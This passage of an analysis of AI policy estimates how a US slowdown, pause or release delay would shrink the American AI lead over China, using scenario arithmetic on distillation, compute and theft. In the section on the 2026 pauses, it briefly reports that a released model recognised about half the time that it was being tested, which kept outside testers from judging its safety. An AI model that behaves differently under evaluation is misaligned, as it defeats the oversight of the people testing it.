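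The effect of limiting automated research is harder to estimate. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought that AI was speeding up research at the leading companies, perhaps noticeably but not enough to transform it, and expected this to change within a few years. If AI makes American research 25% faster (an invented figure), banning its use would reduce American speed to 80% of what it was. A follower that kept up the old American pace would then need 32 months to close a 6.5-month gap. If AI makes research three times as fast, the same ban would reduce American speed to a third, and the lead would last less than ten months. The limit would therefore shrink the lead fastest when AI is doing most of the research, which is also when supporters of pacing most want it.

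### Six months without progress

A complete stop is a harsher test. Suppose that American developers make no progress at all for a fixed time and then carry on at their old speed:

lead left = starting lead − (Chinese speed × length of stop)

If Chinese developers keep their full pace, a six-month American stop reduces a lead of 6.5 months to half a month. If their pace halves when the Americans stop, the lead falls only to 3.5 months.

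The half-speed assumption comes from IFP's estimate that Chinese developers would be 13 months behind without distillation. If they had to rely on their own compute, they would need 13 months to make 6.5 months' worth of progress and reach the level at which the Americans had stopped.

In practice they would probably start out faster than that. American models that are already on sale would still be better than Chinese ones, so there would still be something to copy. Chinese developers would also no longer lose ground while they trained. Epoch AI points out that a follower who immediately understands a new technique still needs perhaps three months for a training run, during which the leader normally moves further ahead. A more realistic assumption is that Chinese speed starts at 100% and falls towards 50% as the gap closes:

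Chinese speed = ½ + ½ × (remaining gap / 6.5)

| Length of American stop | Lead left if China keeps full speed | Lead left if China slows as it catches up | Lead left if China drops to half speed at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 months | 3.8 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | 0.5 months | 1.7 months | 3.5 months |
| 9 months | China 2.5 months ahead | Level | 2 months |
| 12 months | China 5.5 months ahead | China 1.5 months ahead | 0.5 months |

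In all three columns, the United States stays ahead after a six-month stop, but its lead in the first is too small to measure.

The starting lead is uncertain too. It could be as low as 4.5 months just after a strong Chinese release, or 8.5 months if ChinaTalk is right that American companies' unreleased models add about two months to the usual estimates. For a six-month stop, that four-month range matters more than whether Chinese industry moves at full or half speed, which makes a three-month difference. Chinese speed matters more once a stop lasts longer than eight months. With a starting lead of 4.5 months and Chinese industry at full speed, a six-month stop would put China 1.5 months ahead.

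A partial slowdown is much safer. If American developers moved at three-quarters of their previous speed, Chinese developers at full speed would need 26 months to catch up. If the Chinese developers slowed down as they got closer, the gap would settle at about 3.25 months instead of closing.

### Holding finished models back

If American companies delayed releasing each finished model by an extra six months, they could continue their research, but Chinese developers would have to copy models that were six months older. The gap between the best American model inside a company and the best Chinese one would then be between 6.5 months, if copying barely mattered, and 12.5 months, if Chinese progress depended on it completely. ChinaTalk therefore expects a release delay to preserve or widen this gap.

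Public comparisons would give the opposite impression. The best American model on sale would be six months older too, so Chinese models would seem to be 0.5 to 6.5 months behind. Politicians who judged the race by public rankings could easily conclude that the United States had lost its lead because of the delay.

The delay would also hurt American companies' sales, though ChinaTalk doubts that the lost revenue would necessarily go to Chinese competitors. If the loss were large enough, the companies would have less money for chips, which would slow their research too.

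### Where other analyses differ

In describing the problem, Amodei assumes that China keeps its full pace. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes his warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead". Amodei is probably right that China would not choose to slow down. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) reported in July that Beijing was building its own alternative to a Western-led pacing effort instead of waiting for an invitation. ChinaTalk's argument is about whether Chinese developers could keep up their pace, regardless of what they wanted.

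The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is less reassuring about compute. In its scenario of a race between the two countries, China starts to pool its chips in 2026 and puts 10% of the world's AI compute into one national project. The leading American company has only 15 to 20%, because competitors divide the American chips among themselves. By IFP's figures, that advantage of 1.5 to 2 times gives a lead of only about two to three months, and halving American compute would eliminate it.

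ChinaTalk's figure of a 16-fold American advantage depends on China's chips being spread among rival companies, as they still were in late 2026. But if an American slowdown looked like a chance to overtake the United States, Beijing would have a new reason to pool those chips.

Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, suggested that American developers could make do with twice as much research compute as China uses. If they cut back to that level from his estimated ninefold advantage, they would lose about seven months of their lead and have about three left, before counting any help China got from copying. That margin seems thin, but the unused chips would still be in American data centres, and developers could switch them back to research if China got too close.

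In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Anton Leicht (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment objects to a complete stop for a different reason, calling it a "blunder" to halt progress and resume later from a worse position. He prefers pacing, but he says nobody has worked out what it would mean in practice, and he expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version if nobody designs a better one. The arithmetic supports his objection to a stop, since a year at three-quarters speed would shorten the American lead by three months at most, compared with up to twelve for a year's halt.

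Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose a narrower measure in which the government would first define when automated AI research becomes dangerous. Companies that passed that threshold would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or into spreading existing AI. They are not sure that such pacing would do more good than harm, and they want to extend the lead over China to gain time.

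All these proposals depend on knowing where the frontier is. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure it. If he is right, a rule that tied the pace of American AI development to the size of the lead would be very hard to run, and a government would be wise to leave a margin of several months.

### The pauses of 2026

American developers paused some of their work in 2026. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks because its new model, Astra, had proved extremely good at hacking. OpenAI used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. OpenAI says that for two weeks in August it also stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares new models for release. Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer.

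Published estimates of the gap show no visible effect, but they are too imprecise to detect one of the likely size. They put the American lead at about six and a half months in late 2026, compared with an average of seven from 2023 to 2025. The frontier gains about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so two weeks of lost progress amounts to about 0.5 points, while a model's score is uncertain by about two points either way. Even if every American company stopped for a full month, the effect would be hard to detect.

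The pauses also covered only part of each company's work. The frontier is whatever the best company has reached, so if one American company stops, the lead over China shrinks only to the extent that the other American companies don't make up for it.

The record became even harder to interpret in the autumn, when the new chip rule and the defences against distillation arrived. Both should widen the gap, while a pause should narrow it. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the new restrictions could push it into 2027. Bob Chen, a Shanghai venture capitalist quoted in The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026), called the combined short-term effect a "total lockdown". If the gap grows in early 2027, nobody will be able to tell from that how much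 of the American lead a pause gives up.

The pauses are better evidence about how long a company will hold back on its own. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI released Astra even though outside testers had told the company they could not determine whether the model was safe, partly because it recognised about half the time that it was being tested. She argues that each week of delay lets competitors take customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first.

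### What would lose the lead

The reassuring results depend on Chinese developers slowing down when they have less to copy. They would not slow down if they learned to lead, which would take new algorithms and better data of their own. Epoch AI doubts that developers with a tenth of the compute will find these faster than the leaders do. Modern language models and reasoning models both came from companies with plenty of chips. But Epoch AI cannot rule out another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

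According to VOA, Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvements to changes in the model's architecture, not to distillation. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is right, Moonshot, at least, would lose less than half its speed.

Theft could quickly end the American lead. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing American companies' model weights, and in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* he suggests a law that would make companies fix their security before they train more powerful models. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals finished models but stays three to six months behind because American developers have more compute and keep improving their models. If American development stopped completely, a single theft could leave the two countries level for as long as the stop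 lasted. Delaying releases would also increase what China could gain from theft, since American companies' internal models would be further ahead of anything on sale.

The calculations also assume that Chinese developers never go faster than the old frontier pace. AI that speeds up AI research could make that assumption false. If the United States kept its old pace but barred its developers from automating research, and China used automation to double its pace, China would close a 6.5-month lead in 6.5 months.

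Much larger accelerations are possible in theory. The AI Futures Project estimates that if near-superintelligent AI increased research talent a thousandfold, progress would speed up 25-fold, with compute as the bottleneck. At that speed a follower would cover 6.5 months of ordinary progress in about eight days. China would have fewer chips, so it would presumably speed up less. It would also first need models good enough to do the research. A follower 6.5 months behind might have them 6.5 to 13 months after the Americans stopped at that level. If only one country limits automated research, the limit therefore probably has to end or become part of an agreement within about a year.

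Epoch AI notes that companies with more compute can run more copies of their best models as researchers. If both countries automate AI research freely, this could widen the gap even if the ratio of chips stayed the same.

Chinese gains in chips would shorten the time available for any slowdown, since by IFP's figure each doubling of Chinese compute relative to American takes about 3.25 months off the lead. In late 2026 the trend favoured the United States. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented clusters supply a third of the compute available to China for training its most advanced models. The six months in the title refer to a lead in compute, but by IFP's figure, losing that third would set Chinese capability back by about two months.

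Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an IFP estimate that remote access provides nearly a quarter of all Chinese compute and smuggled chips another fifth. If Washington cut off both, the American lead would grow by almost three months, nearly enough to offset the effect of halving American compute.

That would take strict enforcement, which is far from certain. ChinaTalk reports that a week after the Commerce Department issued its rule, Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, and says it is unclear whether the department will now apply the rule. Mint describes possible ways around it, such as renting chips in Japan or Kazakhstan, or bringing in H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong. China's largest companies also have stockpiles. A cap on American compute could lead to more chips reaching China, because Nvidia would seek new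 buyers for chips American developers could no longer use.

China's own factories matter more for a long slowdown. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and American chips will provide about two-thirds of Chinese compute at the end of 2027. *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that only a fifth of the advanced memory made by the Chinese company CXMT is usable.

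Alibaba is already training its next Qwen models on its own chips, according to The Korea Times. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, calls 2027 "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. The AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own AI chips by the early 2030s if Washington enforces its controls poorly, and perhaps not until the late 2030s if enforcement is good. An American slowdown of a year or two would end before either date, but an open-ended one might not.
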